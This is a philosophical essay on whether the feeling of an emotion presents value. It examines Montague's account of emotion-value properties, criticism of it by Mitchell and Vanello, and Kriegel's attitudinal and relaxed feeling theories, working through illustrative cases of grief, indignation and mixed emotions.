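# Evaluative phenomenology: whether value is presented in the feeling of emotion

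## What it means to say that value is presented in feeling

Some philosophers argue that emotions have a kind of felt character through which people experience things as good or bad. Michelle Montague calls it evaluative phenomenology. Philosophers of mind and emotion disagree about what the feeling of an emotion does. On one view, a person evaluates something and a feeling accompanies the evaluation. On the rival view, the feeling is how the thing comes to look sad, funny or offensive to that person in the first place.

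Montague's example, in The Brains Blog's *Emotion and Evaluative Phenomenology*, is the death of a friend. To add some detail, suppose Anna hears by telephone that a friend has died. She understands the news at once. She knows that the death is sad, would sincerely say so, and starts to think about whom to ring. An hour later, while washing up, she feels how sad it is. She has learned no new facts in between, and her opinion of the death hasn't changed. Montague suggests that Anna, who until then only thought that the death was bad, now experiences its badness.

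Anna's emotion at the sink is an occurrent one, a conscious episode that starts and stops. People also use emotion words for dispositions, as when they say Anna loved her friend for twenty years, which was true even while she slept. Mitchell, in *The Irreducibility of Emotional Phenomenology*, sets aside dispositions and unconscious emotions because neither has to feel like anything at the time. Anna's episode does feel like something, and its phenomenal character is what it is like for her to be in it.

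The episode also has intentional content: what it is about, and how it takes that thing to be. The second half of that definition carries most of the weight in what follows. Mitchell, in *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes*, describes a visitor at a zoo who is watching a gorilla and suddenly notices that the cage door is open. The gorilla was in view all along. Now the visitor experiences it as dangerous, and that is a change in content although the animal is the same. (Some writers use the word more widely. Montague, in *What is given in emotion*, counts as content everything of which a person is aware in having the experience.)

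Being dangerous is an evaluative property, a way of being good or bad. Philosophers call such properties thin when they are general, like good and bad, and thick when they are specific, like dangerous, funny or offensive. "Sad" also names a thick property when it describes a death. This is easy to miss because English uses the same word to describe how Anna feels.

### Why theorists give emotions evaluative content

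It is not obvious that an emotion needs to be about value. Anna's sadness, for example, might be only about a death. The usual reason for thinking that value is also involved starts from the distinction between an emotion's particular object and its formal object, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) traces to Anthony Kenny. The particular object is whatever the emotion is about, such as a remark, a dog or a death. The formal object is the property that a person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. When a colleague's remark makes someone indignant, the remark is the particular object and offensiveness is the formal object.

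Mitchell argues for the formal object by considering an account of anger that leaves it out. On this account, anger is only a state with a particular object, plus an awareness of the bodily changes that object causes, such as a faster heartbeat, tense muscles and a grimace. But someone's low social standing can make them angry, embarrassed or regretful, so the particular object does not determine which emotion they feel. Mitchell calls this the individuation problem. The account also has an existence problem, because the same person may on another day believe that their standing is low and feel nothing about it. Since the object is the same, it cannot explain why they have an emotion on one occasion and not the other.

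Bodily feelings might explain the difference between emotions. William James, in the nineteenth century, identified emotion with the awareness of bodily changes, and Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral reactions in fear and in anger are indistinguishable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question of whether emotions have distinct bodily signatures as still open. Mitchell's doubt does not depend much on the answer. People would have to be able to tell hate from anger, or joy from happiness, by bodily feelings alone, and feelings such as a pounding heart don't seem specific enough for that. Some "cool" emotions, such as admiration and regret, may involve no noticeable bodily change. Mitchell grants that none of this refutes the bodily theory. But even a perfect bodily signature would only let people know that they were angry, and would not explain why their standing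 made them angry this time and not last time.

Evaluative content explains well what distinguishes one emotion from another. Anger presents the low standing as a slight, while sadness presents it as a loss. Similarly, one death can grieve a daughter and relieve a creditor. Evaluative content also explains how people can give reasons for their emotions. Someone who is angry can defend the anger by pointing to the other person's deprecatory tone, because such a tone is an instance of a slight. Nobody can defend the taste of chocolate in this way. However, the values closely match the names of the emotions (the fearsome for fear, the disgusting for disgust). This raises a real worry for fitting-attitude accounts, which explain a thing's value by the emotion that it would be fitting to have towards it.

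Evaluative content only partly solves the existence problem. It distinguishes grief from the bare belief that a friend is dead, but not from the judgement that the death is grievous, which Mitchell accepts a person can make without grieving. Anna did so for an hour before her grief began. Her judgement and her grief have the same particular object and apparently ascribe the same property to it, so they must differ in some other way. The natural candidate is how the emotion feels, though a theorist could also appeal to motivation or attention.

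Mitchell's argument covers only typical emotions. It leaves out reflexes such as the startle at a loud noise, which may happen too quickly to involve any evaluation. The argument also shows at most that emotions have some essential tie to value. Deonna and Teroni, in *The Emotions*, accept this tie but deny that value is part of the content of emotions.

### The comparison with colour

The claim that feeling presents value needs an explanation of how a feeling could do so. Almost everyone explains it by comparison with colour. Montague writes on the Brains Blog that a person blind from birth can know that a ripe tomato is red, because others have said so, and in another sense not know what red is. A sighted person who looks at the tomato sees the red on its skin. Anna's knowledge in the first hour is something like the blind person's, and her experience at the sink is something like sight.

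The comparison claims, in part, that the value appears to belong to the object. Poellner (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion*, takes this point from the early twentieth-century phenomenologist Max Scheler. Scheler thought that when we admire a landscape, the landscape itself looks sublime, just as a blue flower itself looks blue. We don't see a neutral landscape and also have a pleasant glow, any more than we see a colourless flower and also have a blue sensation. Poellner supports this with an example. Someone's manner at a party puts you off, and you would describe what puts you off as its devious insincerity. Even on reflection, you could not name the facial movements that give it away. So your emotion can hardly appear to you as a response to those movements, and it is difficult to describe what it does appear to respond to without using an evaluative word. This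 is good evidence about how emotion seems from the inside, but it does not yet show that the evaluative element comes from the feeling.

The other part of the claim is that the value appears by way of the feeling, as red appears by way of what it is like to see it, and that someone who lacks the feeling misses something. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, illustrates this with cherry red. People cannot make many of the possible judgements about that shade until they have sensed it, and, Johnston argues, people who have never been moved by the particular way in which a thing is charming or horrific are ignorant of that value. This is persuasive within its scope, but Johnston is discussing values more specific than any that have names, and being drawn to things or repelled by them, which on his account comes before emotion proper. It is much easier to believe that Anna needs feeling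 to grasp the exact way in which this death is sad than that she needs it to grasp that the death is bad.

One can compare emotion to perception without treating emotion as a sixth sense. Anna had to hear about the death before she could feel anything about it, and there is no sense organ for sadness. The comparison also allows for mistaken emotions. A visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may feel that it is dangerous while judging that it is safe, much as a pencil in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The comparison is also neutral on whether values exist independently of our feelings. David Hume wrote that taste works by "gilding and staining" natural objects with colours borrowed from sentiment, and a follower of Hume can agree that the death looks sad to Anna while denying that it has any such property in itself. Johnston rejects Hume's picture, but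 needs separate arguments to do so. Perceptualism, the view that emotions are or closely resemble perceptual experiences of value, takes the comparison furthest, but one can find the comparison helpful without accepting perceptualism.

### Four theses about feeling and value

So far "presented in feeling" has been doing duty for several different ideas. They come apart into at least these four, in order of how closely they tie value to feeling:

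1. Accompaniment: when a person evaluates something emotionally, a feeling goes with the evaluation.
2. Causation: the feeling brings the evaluation about.
3. The constitution claim: the feeling is what makes the value appear to the person.
4. The exclusivity claim: only felt states can have evaluative content at all.

Someone who holds only the accompaniment thesis will say that Anna at the sink has the same judgement as before, plus a sinking sensation, and that her evaluation would be intact without the sensation. Deonna and Teroni discuss "add-on" theories of this sort, which supplement an evaluative judgement with a layer of feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "composite" view, on which fear of the ice combines a feeling that is not about anything with a thought about the ice. Defenders of such theories must explain why Anna's feeling seems to be about the death.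 One answer, which Poellner reports from Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire, draws an analogy with a cook who seems to see that a reddening hotplate is hot, although the impression of heat comes from the cook's knowledge of hotplates rather than from vision.

None of this requires the feeling to cause anything, and the causal order may well be the reverse. Many psychologists hold that an appraisal of the situation causes the emotion. *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (Müller 2021) defends the philosophical view that awareness of value comes before the emotion. On this view, Anna feels awful because she already sees that the death is sad.

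Now suppose that the feeling does cause an evaluation. Anna had thought of her friend's death as just part of the week's bad news, and the sinking feeling leads her to conclude that it is a grave loss. The feeling has made a difference, but an old photograph or a talk with the friend's brother could have made the same kind of difference. A feeling can also cause an evaluation without revealing anything. Poellner imagines someone who has been irritable since receiving bad news and who snaps in the evening at a partner's innocent remark. The irritation may well lead this person to judge the remark rude, but it would be odd to say that it had revealed the remark's rudeness.

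According to the constitution claim, Anna's feeling sad about the death is, at least in part, the death's appearing sad to her, rather than a cause of that appearance. If she stopped feeling sad, the death would no longer appear sad to her, whatever she still judged about it. Montague writes that people attribute value to things "partly in virtue of" an emotion's evaluative phenomenology. It is only partly so because Anna must also understand who has died. The claim attributes phenomenal intentionality to emotion, which is the aboutness that a state has in virtue of its phenomenal character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example of a person who represents a red cube just by having an experience with a certain reddish and cubical feel.

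The constitution claim is easily confused with the weaker claim that an emotion's feeling and its representation of value are inseparable. Perceptualists usually hold the weaker claim, as Milona explains in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, though Milona takes no side on whether the feeling or the representation is more basic. The constitution claim adds that the feeling explains the representation. A philosopher who thinks that the content of an experience fixes its feel will accept that the two are inseparable but deny that the feel explains the content. So an argument for inseparability, however good, does not establish the constitution claim.

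The exclusivity claim is stronger still, as Anna's case shows. When she falls asleep that night, she still believes that the death is sad, in the sense in which people keep their beliefs overnight, but she feels nothing in having that belief. If it is still a belief about something's being sad, then an unfelt state has evaluative content and the exclusivity claim is false, even though the constitution claim may be true of her hour of grief. Defenders of exclusivity can reply that a sleeper's belief strictly has no content, or that what she really has is a disposition to conscious thoughts that do have content. But these replies rest on a general theory of how minds come to be about anything, which the phenomenology of sadness does not supply. Montague does hold a general view of this kind. In an exchange with a reader beneath the Brains Blog post, she denies that a non-conscious machine would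 have any thought content, about value or anything else.

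## Emotion-value properties: Montague's account

Montague developed this view in the paper *The Logic, Intentionality, and Phenomenology of Emotion* (2009), the chapter *Evaluative Phenomenology* (2014) and the last chapter of *The Given* (2016). The view consists of five claims. First, in having emotions, people attribute properties such as being sad or disgusting to things in the world, and they experience these as properties the things have in their own right. Second, these properties are value properties. Third, emotions always have their own kind of felt character, in addition to any accompanying thoughts and bodily sensations. Fourth, emotions give people a distinctive awareness of value. The fifth is the constitution claim, that people attribute value to things partly in virtue of that felt character. The other four explain what the feeling is supposed to present and why no other part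 of an emotion could present it in the same way.

### Sad deaths and sad people

Montague calls the properties that emotions attribute to things "emotion-value properties". People often ascribe them in ordinary speech, as when they call a boss annoying, a wedding joyous or the behaviour of irresponsible bankers contemptible. "Sad" is the awkward case, because one may suspect that only people can really be sad, and that calling a death sad is short for saying that it makes people sad.

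Montague replies on the Brains Blog that emotions would then be merely subjective in a way that they typically are not. Anna's sadness is about what has happened to her friend, not about the effect of the news on Anna. This seems right about how grief feels. If Anna is low all afternoon because she skipped lunch, she will not conclude that the skipped lunch was sad. And she may agree that a stranger's death is sad although reading about it did not make her sad. These cases support Montague by showing that Anna does not use "sad" to mean "causes sadness in me", but they count only against that crude causal reading. A philosopher who says that a sad event is one to which sadness is the fitting response can accept both cases, and nothing in Montague's reply rules that view out.

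In the doctoral thesis *Emotion and Value*, Vanello (2016) notes that Montague intends her claim to be only about experience, which does not commit her to realism about value. Montague's wording sometimes goes further. On the blog, she writes that her feelings "correctly register" the disvalue of her friend's death, though she adds in the same sentence that the disvalue is, or appears to be, independent of her.

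Simon Frith, a reader of the blog, tests the claim with a case in which Anna is saddened by a friend's death while Boris, the friend's enemy, celebrates it. He thinks that once Anna recognises this, she should accept that the death is sad only for her and the other friends, not in itself. Montague answers that disagreement does not lead straight to relativism, since one of the two may be right and the other wrong. She also agrees with another commenter that, as in misleading perception, something can appear objectively sad to a person who doubts, on reflection, that it really is.

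Frith was not satisfied, because in a factual dispute one can appeal to a qualified third party, but nobody is qualified to correct Anna about her own feelings. That is true, but Anna's authority covers only how she feels, not whether the death is as it appears to her. Still, Frith is right that Montague has not said how anyone could find out whether Anna or Boris is mistaken. Perhaps neither is. In the same collection as Montague, Cain Todd argues that whether an emotion fits its object always depends on the interests and values of a person or group (reported in Seidman's 2015 review of *Emotion and Value*). If Todd is right, Anna and Boris can each have a fitting emotion.

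Even this would not refute Montague's claim about experience. Boris may well feel that the world is better for the death, not merely that it pleases him, and in that case both of them experience the value as belonging to the event. Their disagreement is a serious problem for the view that emotions detect values that exist independently of us, but a much smaller one for the view that emotions present values as if they existed independently of us.

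Frith also asked about moods. A person with clinical depression may feel terrible about nothing in particular, so there seems to be no object to have the value. In the 2009 paper, Montague set such cases aside as moods rather than emotions. On the blog, she is inclined to say that moods have objects too, and that everything is presented to a depressed person as bad.

### A feel of its own kind

Montague considers two familiar candidates for the feeling through which emotions might present value, and rejects both. One is cognitive phenomenology, which is what it is like to think or judge something, as distinct from any images or sensations that go with the thought. She believes that cognitive phenomenology exists, so she cannot say that Anna's judgement in the first hour had no felt character. She even allows that a conscious judgement that a death is sad is an experience that represents value.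 But in the 2009 paper she distinguishes representing value from experiencing it, and holds that emotions do both. Her evidence is the felt difference between judging that a death is sad and feeling its sadness, and she attributes this difference to how each state represents value.

The other candidate is bodily sensation. Montague is willing to suppose that emotions always, and even necessarily, come with bodily sensations, such as a racing heart in anger, a tight throat in fear, or something like fatigue in sadness. But she denies that these sensations make up the "psychic deflation" of being sad. Her first reason is introspective. Her anguish about her sister, who has Down syndrome and has had to find her own way in the world apart from the family, does not seem to her to be a set of bodily sensations. Her second reason is that evaluative phenomenology is essentially representational,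 whereas a pain or a feeling of fatigue is not representational in the same way.

The introspective reason will persuade those who find the same thing in their own case, but a follower of William James may report only sensations. The other reason looks more decisive, but it depends on a disputed view of sensation. Mitchell discusses David Bain's theory that an unpleasant pain represents a condition of one's body as bad for one. If Bain is right, some bodily sensations do represent value. Montague could then use Mitchell's answer to Bain, that a pain is about the body while Anna's grief is about her friend. This is a better argument because it depends on what the feeling is about, not on whether sensations represent anything. But it assumes that the feeling in grief is itself about the friend, which someone who explains the grief as a thought plus some sensations would deny.

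The feel of an emotion could also be a combination of the two candidates, perhaps with other ingredients such as pleasure and desire, even if neither candidate accounts for it alone. Uriah Kriegel defends a view of this kind.

Montague's positive description starts from valence, the positive or negative character of a feeling. According to the 2014 chapter, positive feeling represents value and negative feeling represents disvalue. This explains how Anna could experience the death as bad. It doesn't explain how she could experience it as sad, since fear and anger are also negative but present their objects as dangerous and offensive, respectively. On the blog, Montague says that the negative feeling comes "in the specific mode of sadness". So the mode, not the valence, must account for the thick property, and the contrast between positive and negative isn't enough to explain how it does so.

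### The grant and the best friend

The 2009 paper also gives a logical argument that emotions are a distinct kind of mental state, against cognitivism, the view that every emotion reduces to non-emotional states such as beliefs and desires. Kriegel reconstructs the argument with an example about a grant in *Cognitivism about Emotion and the Alleged Hyperopacity of Emotional Content* (2016).

Clara and her best friend Jimmy are the only applicants for a grant that only one person can win, and Jimmy wins it. Clara is happy that Jimmy succeeded and sad that she failed. Because they are the only applicants, Jimmy's success is Clara's failure. If Clara had not realised this, she could have believed that Jimmy succeeded without believing that she failed. Philosophers call belief opaque because one cannot always swap two descriptions of the same thing in a report of what someone believes. Once Clara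 is fully aware that his success is her failure, she cannot rationally believe that he succeeded without believing that she failed. But even then, she can rationally be happy that he succeeded without being at all happy that she failed. A context in which the swap fails even with full awareness is called hyper-opaque.

In Kriegel's reconstruction, the argument then runs:

1. Some emotions are hyper-opaque and not inherently motivating.
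2. No beliefs are hyper-opaque.
3. All desires are inherently motivating.
4. So some emotions do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

Given the steps about motivation, the cognitivist cannot use desire to supply what belief lacks. Clara feels no pull to bring about Jimmy's success, which has already happened.

Kriegel disputes both halves. People have wishes that do not motivate them, such as the wish to have been born in the sixties. Clara's happiness could therefore include a wish for Jimmy to have succeeded. She might not notice it, because a wish that has come true is much harder to find by introspection than a frustrated one.

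The reply to hyper-opacity depends on a distinction between facts and events. That Clara strolled in the park and that she strolled in the park slowly are two facts, but her stroll and her slow stroll are one event. If Clara is happy about a fact, it is no surprise that she is happy that Jimmy succeeded but not that she failed, because these are different facts and there is no identity for her to be aware of. On the event reading, his success and her failure are the same event, but it is no longer clear that she is simply happy about it. If she fully grasps that it is one event, the reasonable reaction is ambivalence. The argument needs premises that are clearly true and a conclusion that is clearly false, and Kriegel concludes that neither reading provides both.

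This reply seems to me correct about the identity, but Montague could restate the argument without it. Clara knows that if Jimmy succeeded, she failed. Believing that he succeeded therefore rationally commits her to believing that she failed, while being happy that he succeeded does not commit her to being happy that she failed. This shows that happiness that Jimmy succeeded is not just the belief that he did, but few cognitivists ever thought it was. They appeal to wishes, or to the judgement that it is good that Jimmy succeeded, and Clara can likewise wish for his success, or judge it good, without wishing for her own failure or judging that good. So the restated argument does not count against the more plausible kinds of cognitivism. It also has no premise about how happiness feels, so even a sound version would need a further step to establish evaluative phenomenology.

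### The feeling as a secondary object

Montague also holds that in grief the feeling itself appears to Anna, along with the death. *The Given* generalises this to the claim that experience is as much about itself as about the world. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that every conscious act has two objects. Melkonian, in *As is the Intentional Object of Emotion so must be its Phenomenology?*, quotes Brentano's example of hearing, whose primary object is a sound and whose secondary object is the hearing of it. In the 2009 paper, Montague narrows the secondary object to part of the experience's felt character. The primary object of Anna's sadness is her friend's death, which appears sad, and the secondary object is the negative feel of her sadness.

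Montague uses the secondary object to explain how people come to attribute properties to things, again with colour as the model. Michael Tye thinks that when he looks at the ocean, he experiences blue as a property of the water and not of his experience. Montague holds that Tye represents the water as blue only in virtue of being aware of what his experience of blue is like. In *Perception*, another post on the same blog, she writes that one can "read" a kind of representational content off an experience's felt character, and that the "reddish" feel of seeing a ball is enough by itself for the perceiver to attribute colour to it.

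But a reddish feel belongs to the experience and redness to the ball, so something has to connect them. Montague's answer, which Vanello quotes from the 2014 chapter, is resemblance. Anna experiences the negative feeling in her sadness as itself bad, and this badness resembles the badness she attributes to the death. Partly because of this resemblance, the feeling represents the death as bad. Montague adds that the feeling seems to its subject to represent the disvalue exactly as it is.

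Mitchell objects that this misdescribes ordinary emotion. Anna at the sink, for example, is thinking about her friend, not about her own feeling. People can attend to their feelings, as when they reflect on them. But Mitchell argues that until they do, the feeling is only the means by which they are aware of the object's value, and that adding a relation to the feeling as an object too overcomplicates the experience.

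Montague can reply that being aware of a feeling does not require attending to it. A reader of *Awareness of Awareness*, another post on the blog, took her to mean something other than focal attention. She did not object, and questioned only whether people need focal attention to remember things. If her reply is right, Anna need not be dividing her attention between the death and herself, but it does not follow that she is aware of her feeling as an object. Anna could say at once that she felt sad if someone asked, but we would expect the same if she became aware of the feeling as an object only when asked. Some philosophers, such as Dan Zahavi, hold that people are aware of their experiences in a way that involves no relation to an object. Montague finds that idea elusive, which leaves her with either an amended version of Brentano's structure or no awareness of the feeling at all.

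The appeal to resemblance faces a separate difficulty. Mitchell points out, in discussing Bain, that anger can feel good. Someone indignant about an act of cruelty experiences the act as bad but may find the indignation satisfying. If people represented an act as bad because they experienced their own feeling as bad, satisfying indignation should be impossible, or at least should not present its object as bad. Montague could say that indignation stays negative in some sense even when a person enjoys it, but she would then need to explain that sense without appealing to the badness of what the indignation is about. Fear raises a similar problem. Mitchell notes in *The Attitudinal Opacity of Emotional Experience* that when a person introspects on fear, what seems fearsome is still the thing feared, not the fear.

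### Whether the feeling still discloses anything

Vanello starts from this appeal to resemblance and concludes that Montague's theory turns into the kind it was supposed to replace, one on which feelings are qualia. Qualia, in this sense, are felt properties of an experience that are not about anything. Montague, as Vanello acknowledges, does not believe in such qualia. She holds that the felt character of an experience is what makes it about something. Vanello argues that her explanation of how this happens fails, leaving only qualia.

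Vanello argues that, on Montague's theory, Anna is aware of both the negative feel of her experience and the sadness of the death. The two are supposed to resemble each other. Vanello suggests that the feeling is bad in that it hurts to feel sad. In that case Anna attributes sadness to the death because being sad hurts her, which is oddly egoistic. She would more naturally say that the death is sad because she will never speak to her friend again, or because her friend's daughter has lost her mother. It is also unclear how a hurtful feeling resembles a daughter's loss. Vanello also objects that the theory has Anna evaluate the feeling and then compare it with something else, when we expected the feeling itself to do the evaluating.

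Vanello thinks that without resemblance, the only plausible connection between the feeling of grief and the death is that the death causes the feeling. That causal connection does not disclose anything about the death's value. Vanello compares it to a paper cut. Someone who gets a paper cut learns what it feels like. A brother who has never had one can still see that paper cuts skin, and the pain would not reveal anything more to him about the paper. If grief is like this, a being without emotions would miss a feeling but nothing about value.

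The charge of egoism is the weakest part of the objection because it depends on confusing the reasons why the death is sad with the way its sadness appears to Anna. A tomato is red because of the pigments in its skin, and it looks red to someone because of what their experience is like. These explanations are compatible. Similarly, the daughter's loss can make the death sad while Anna's feeling makes it appear sad. Montague says only that people attribute value partly in virtue of the feeling, not that the feeling is their reason for doing so.

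The point about resemblance is harder to answer, and I think Montague would do better to give resemblance up. That wouldn't leave causation as the only option. Vanello moves from the failure of one explanation of how the feeling represents value to the conclusion that it doesn't represent value by its nature, and this step needs an argument. Montague already says that evaluative phenomenology is essentially representational. She could hold that feeling sad about the death is already a way of representing it as sad, so there is never a bare feeling that has to be connected with the death. On this version Anna does not evaluate her feeling or compare it with anything, so the complaint about the feeling's job no longer applies either. The paper cut would then be a poor comparison, since nobody thinks the pain of a cut presents the paper as being any particular way.

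This reply gives up resemblance, which was the part of the theory that explained how a feeling could present value, so Montague has to take the connection between them as basic. Basic connections are not always objectionable, and every theory of how minds represent things probably leaves something unexplained. But a critic who doubts that feelings represent value at all will learn nothing from being told that they do so by nature. The reply also doesn't explain why one negative feeling should present a death as sad and another a remark as offensive.

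Even in its revised form, the theory explains only how value appears. Vanello wants a theory on which feelings also disclose the value things actually have, and so give people knowledge they could not get otherwise. Vanello concedes that Montague does not, strictly speaking, set out to argue for this, so the lack of disclosure does not refute her five claims. It does matter to Montague's further suggestion that someone without emotions could not really know what value is. To get from appearance to knowledge, she would need an account of what value is, which her description of the feeling does not provide.

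## Presenting as good and presenting as important: Kriegel's account

Montague's account requires emotions to have a felt character of their own, because she thinks that neither thoughts nor bodily sensations could present value as grief does. Uriah Kriegel started out with the same intuition but never found an argument that settled the matter for him. In *The Varieties of Consciousness* (2015), he concludes that describing the stream of consciousness requires six basic kinds of felt character, and emotion is not among them. He reached this conclusion through an idea about how experiences evaluate things, which is useful even to people who reject his list.

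### Value in the manner of presenting

Kriegel (2016), in *Précis of The Varieties of Consciousness*, compares judging that you own a private jet with wanting to own one. Both experiences are about your owning a private jet, but when you judge, you take this to be true, and when you want, you take it to be good. If you only entertained the idea, you would take no stand on it. In Kriegel's terms, judgement presents-as-true, desire presents-as-good, and entertaining merely-presents. He calls these properties attitudinal because they concern how an experience presents something, not what it presents. He also holds that they are felt, so part of what it is like to want a jet is what it is like to take something as good.

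The hyphens in "presenting-as-good" mark goodness as part of the attitude rather than its content. If you believe that chocolate is good, goodness is part of the content of your belief, and the belief presents that content as true. If you want chocolate, the content of your desire is just chocolate, and the desire presents it as good. Kriegel gives a reason for this analysis in *Brentano's Evaluative-Attitudinal Account of Will and Emotion*. People who want chocolate want the chocolate itself, not for it to be good. Yet in wanting it they are somehow committed to its goodness, so the goodness must belong to the wanting. The analysis allows for people wanting what they believe to be bad, such as their boss's embarrassment. Kriegel thinks that the desire then conflicts with the belief, as when a pencil in water looks bent to someone who believes it is straight.

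Kriegel argues similarly about truth, with an example reported in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Varieties of Consciousness*. Balzac tells the readers of *Father Goriot* that everything in the novel is true, but they still read it as fiction because he says so inside the novel. Similarly, adding "and this is true" to the content of a thought doesn't turn the thought into a belief, so the commitment to truth must come from the attitude. Kriegel also argues that we can entertain a proposition and later come to believe that same proposition. The reviewer objects that "p is true" and "p may or may not be true" are different contents, so the difference between believing and entertaining could still lie in the content. But the Balzac example seems to answer this, because one can entertain the thought that p is true without believing it. The reviewer would need a content that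 nobody could entertain without believing, and it is hard to think of one.

The argument about goodness is less secure. It shows that the person's desire is not for goodness, but a desire could represent the chocolate as good and still be only for the chocolate. This gap in the argument also matters for emotion, where Deonna and Teroni likewise assign value to the attitude.

### Beautiful, valuable or important

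To test whether a kind of experience has a basic felt character of its own, Kriegel looked for a property F such that all experiences of that kind, and no others, present their objects as F. Finding one would be some reason to count the kind as basic. He describes the result of applying this test to emotion in *Emotional Phenomenology* (The Brains Blog, 2015).

He considered beauty because people sometimes speak of the true, the good and the beautiful, and he had already paired judgement with the true and desire with the good. But indignation about the Armenian genocide does not present the genocide as beautiful. Beauty suits at most one kind of emotion, the delight that Kriegel finds at the core of aesthetic experience.

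Value is a better candidate. Happiness about the weather presents the weather as good, and indignation presents its object as bad. These are two properties and the test requires one, but Kriegel handles this by defining presenting-as-valuable as presenting either as good or as bad. The deeper problem is that desires and decisions also present things as good, so they would count as emotions too. Someone who decides to do the dishes first and then walk the dog takes that order to be good, but doesn't seem to feel an emotion about it.

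Kriegel was most tempted by the proposal that emotions present their objects as important. Many things are good or bad, but only some are worth getting agitated about. On this proposal, indignation presents the genocide as bad because indignation is a negative experience, and as important because indignation is an emotion. Kriegel supports the proposal with the case of a passenger who has no appointment to keep but is angry that the subway is two minutes late. The anger seems inappropriate, and the proposal explains this by holding that the anger presents an unimportant delay as important.

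This example is weaker than it looks, because the anger could be inappropriate for other reasons. If anger presents its object as a slight, anger at a two-minute delay is inappropriate whether or not it also presents the delay as important, because the delay slights nobody. The anger may also present something slightly bad as very bad. To isolate importance, Kriegel would need an emotion that presents the right kind and degree of value but wrongly presents its object as important. Amusement raises the opposite difficulty, since people can laugh at a pun without seeming to take it as important. Kriegel could reply that they take it as worth a moment's notice, but the same is true of almost any experience. Zaborowski makes a related point in a 2019 review of *The Varieties of Consciousness*. Kriegel himself remarks that the objects of perception and intellectual attention are important too,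 and Zaborowski adds the objects of thinking and desiring. If these experiences also present their objects as important, importance does not set emotion apart from them.

Even if importance passed, it would have the same limit as valence in Montague's account. Grief, fear and indignation would all present their objects as important, so something else would have to present the death as sad and the remark as offensive.

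### The relaxed feeling theory

The alternative is that the feel of an emotion is a combination of other kinds of felt character. Kriegel, in *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion*, arrives at this idea by dividing William James's theory into the claim that an emotion is essentially a feeling and the claim that the feeling consists of bodily sensations. Many later philosophers accepted the second claim and concluded that an emotion must be more than a feeling. Kriegel keeps the first claim and rejects the second. When he thinks back to grieving for his grandfather as an adolescent, he finds that the experience of losing a person, not of anything in his body, was central to the grief. He finds that this loss was part of what the grief felt like, rather than something he registered unconsciously while his body supplied the feeling.

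That early paper left open whether the combination also included an irreducible emotional ingredient. The 2015 version, which Mitchell quotes, has four ingredients, none of them irreducibly emotional. They are bodily phenomenology (the felt awareness of one's own body), algedonic phenomenology (the feel of pleasure and displeasure), cognitive phenomenology (the feel of taking something to be true), and conative phenomenology (in which one takes an end as good and feels a pull to act). Having such a combination makes a state an emotion, and the particular combination makes it grief or fear. Kriegel calls this the relaxed feeling theory, and he relaxes it further to allow for unconscious emotions.

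Suppose a manager presents a junior colleague's work to the board as his own, and Marta, who is at the table, is indignant. Her face gets hot and her jaw tightens. The experience is unpleasant. She is conscious that the manager has wronged her colleague, and she feels a push to speak up, even if she says nothing. According to the theory, nothing else contributes to how her indignation feels. Kriegel suggests that frustration may feel just the same in the body. If Marta had instead been failing to open her slides, her face might have been just as hot, but she would have been conscious of a failure rather than an injustice.

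The early paper treats the push to put things right as typical of indignation and leaves open whether it is essential. Zaborowski finds this puzzling, because Kriegel does not say how often he means by "often". Grief is a harder case. Anna can't do anything about her friend's death, and it is not obvious that she feels a push to do anything. She may wish that her friend were alive, but Kriegel's reply to the grant argument relies on wishes that don't motivate. Kriegel could say that the conative ingredient is sometimes only a wish, which would make the theory easier to defend but less definite. Mitchell goes further and argues that an emotion can occur without the four-part combination.

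The theory also changes where value comes into an emotion. The wrongness of what the manager did is part of the content of Marta's conscious judgement. Her displeasure presents something as bad, and her urge to speak presents speaking up as good. So thin value comes from how she experiences things, while the thick property that distinguishes indignation from frustration comes from what she judges. Anna, however, had already judged that the death was sad an hour before she grieved. Her grief at the sink presumably added displeasure and bodily heaviness, and perhaps a change in the thought itself. Kriegel observes that many bereaved people struggle for hours to grasp that the person has ceased to exist, and he counts this as part of the cognitive phenomenology of grief. Anna may have finally grasped it at the sink. This is a real alternative to Montague's description, and introspection alone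 probably can't decide between them.

Anna's displeasure is harder to account for. In the *Précis*, Kriegel's examples are pleasure in a cup of coffee, which presents the coffee as good, and the pain of a stubbed toe, which presents the state of the toe as bad. He classes both as sensory. But Anna doesn't perceive her friend's death. If her displeasure presents only her own bodily state as bad, it doesn't present the death as bad. Kriegel therefore seems to need a kind of displeasure that can be about something a person is only thinking of. He can posit one, but it would closely resemble the evaluative phenomenology that Montague describes.

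The reduction also depends on cognitive phenomenology, whose existence many philosophers doubt. Kriegel defends it by imagining Zoe, a mathematician who has lost all her senses and feels neither pleasure nor pain, but still sometimes realises how a proof must go. How electrical activity in her neurons could be that realisation is as puzzling as how it could be a pain, and Kriegel takes this puzzle to be the mark of felt character. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that a sceptic can explain the puzzle without appealing to feeling, as a puzzle about how Zoe's brain states could be about mathematics. If the sceptic is right about Zoe, there is no felt grasp of injustice to be an ingredient of indignation, and the reduction loses the part that separated indignation from frustration.

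### Attention and the burden of proof

A defender of basic emotional phenomenology can object that the four ingredients don't make up the whole feel of an emotion, because they leave out how it presents its object as important. On The Brains Blog, Kriegel offers the reductionist an answer. Human minds are built so that having an emotion about something tends to draw attention to it, and it is the attention that presents the thing as important. Marta's indignation makes her keep thinking about the meeting, and the meeting seems important to her because she keeps thinking about it. The link between emotion and attention is contingent, so a creature with a different mind could be indignant without finding anything important.

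This proposal depends on attention presenting things as important even when no emotion is involved. A dripping tap can hold the attention of someone trying to read, yet not seem important. The reductionist could reply that the tap does seem important but the reader knows it isn't, as with the pencil. Conversely, a patient may be anxious about tomorrow's scan while concentrating on a spreadsheet, and the scan seems to matter throughout, though perhaps some attention keeps slipping to it. Neither case refutes the proposal, but they suggest that attention and felt importance can occur without each other more easily than the proposal allows.

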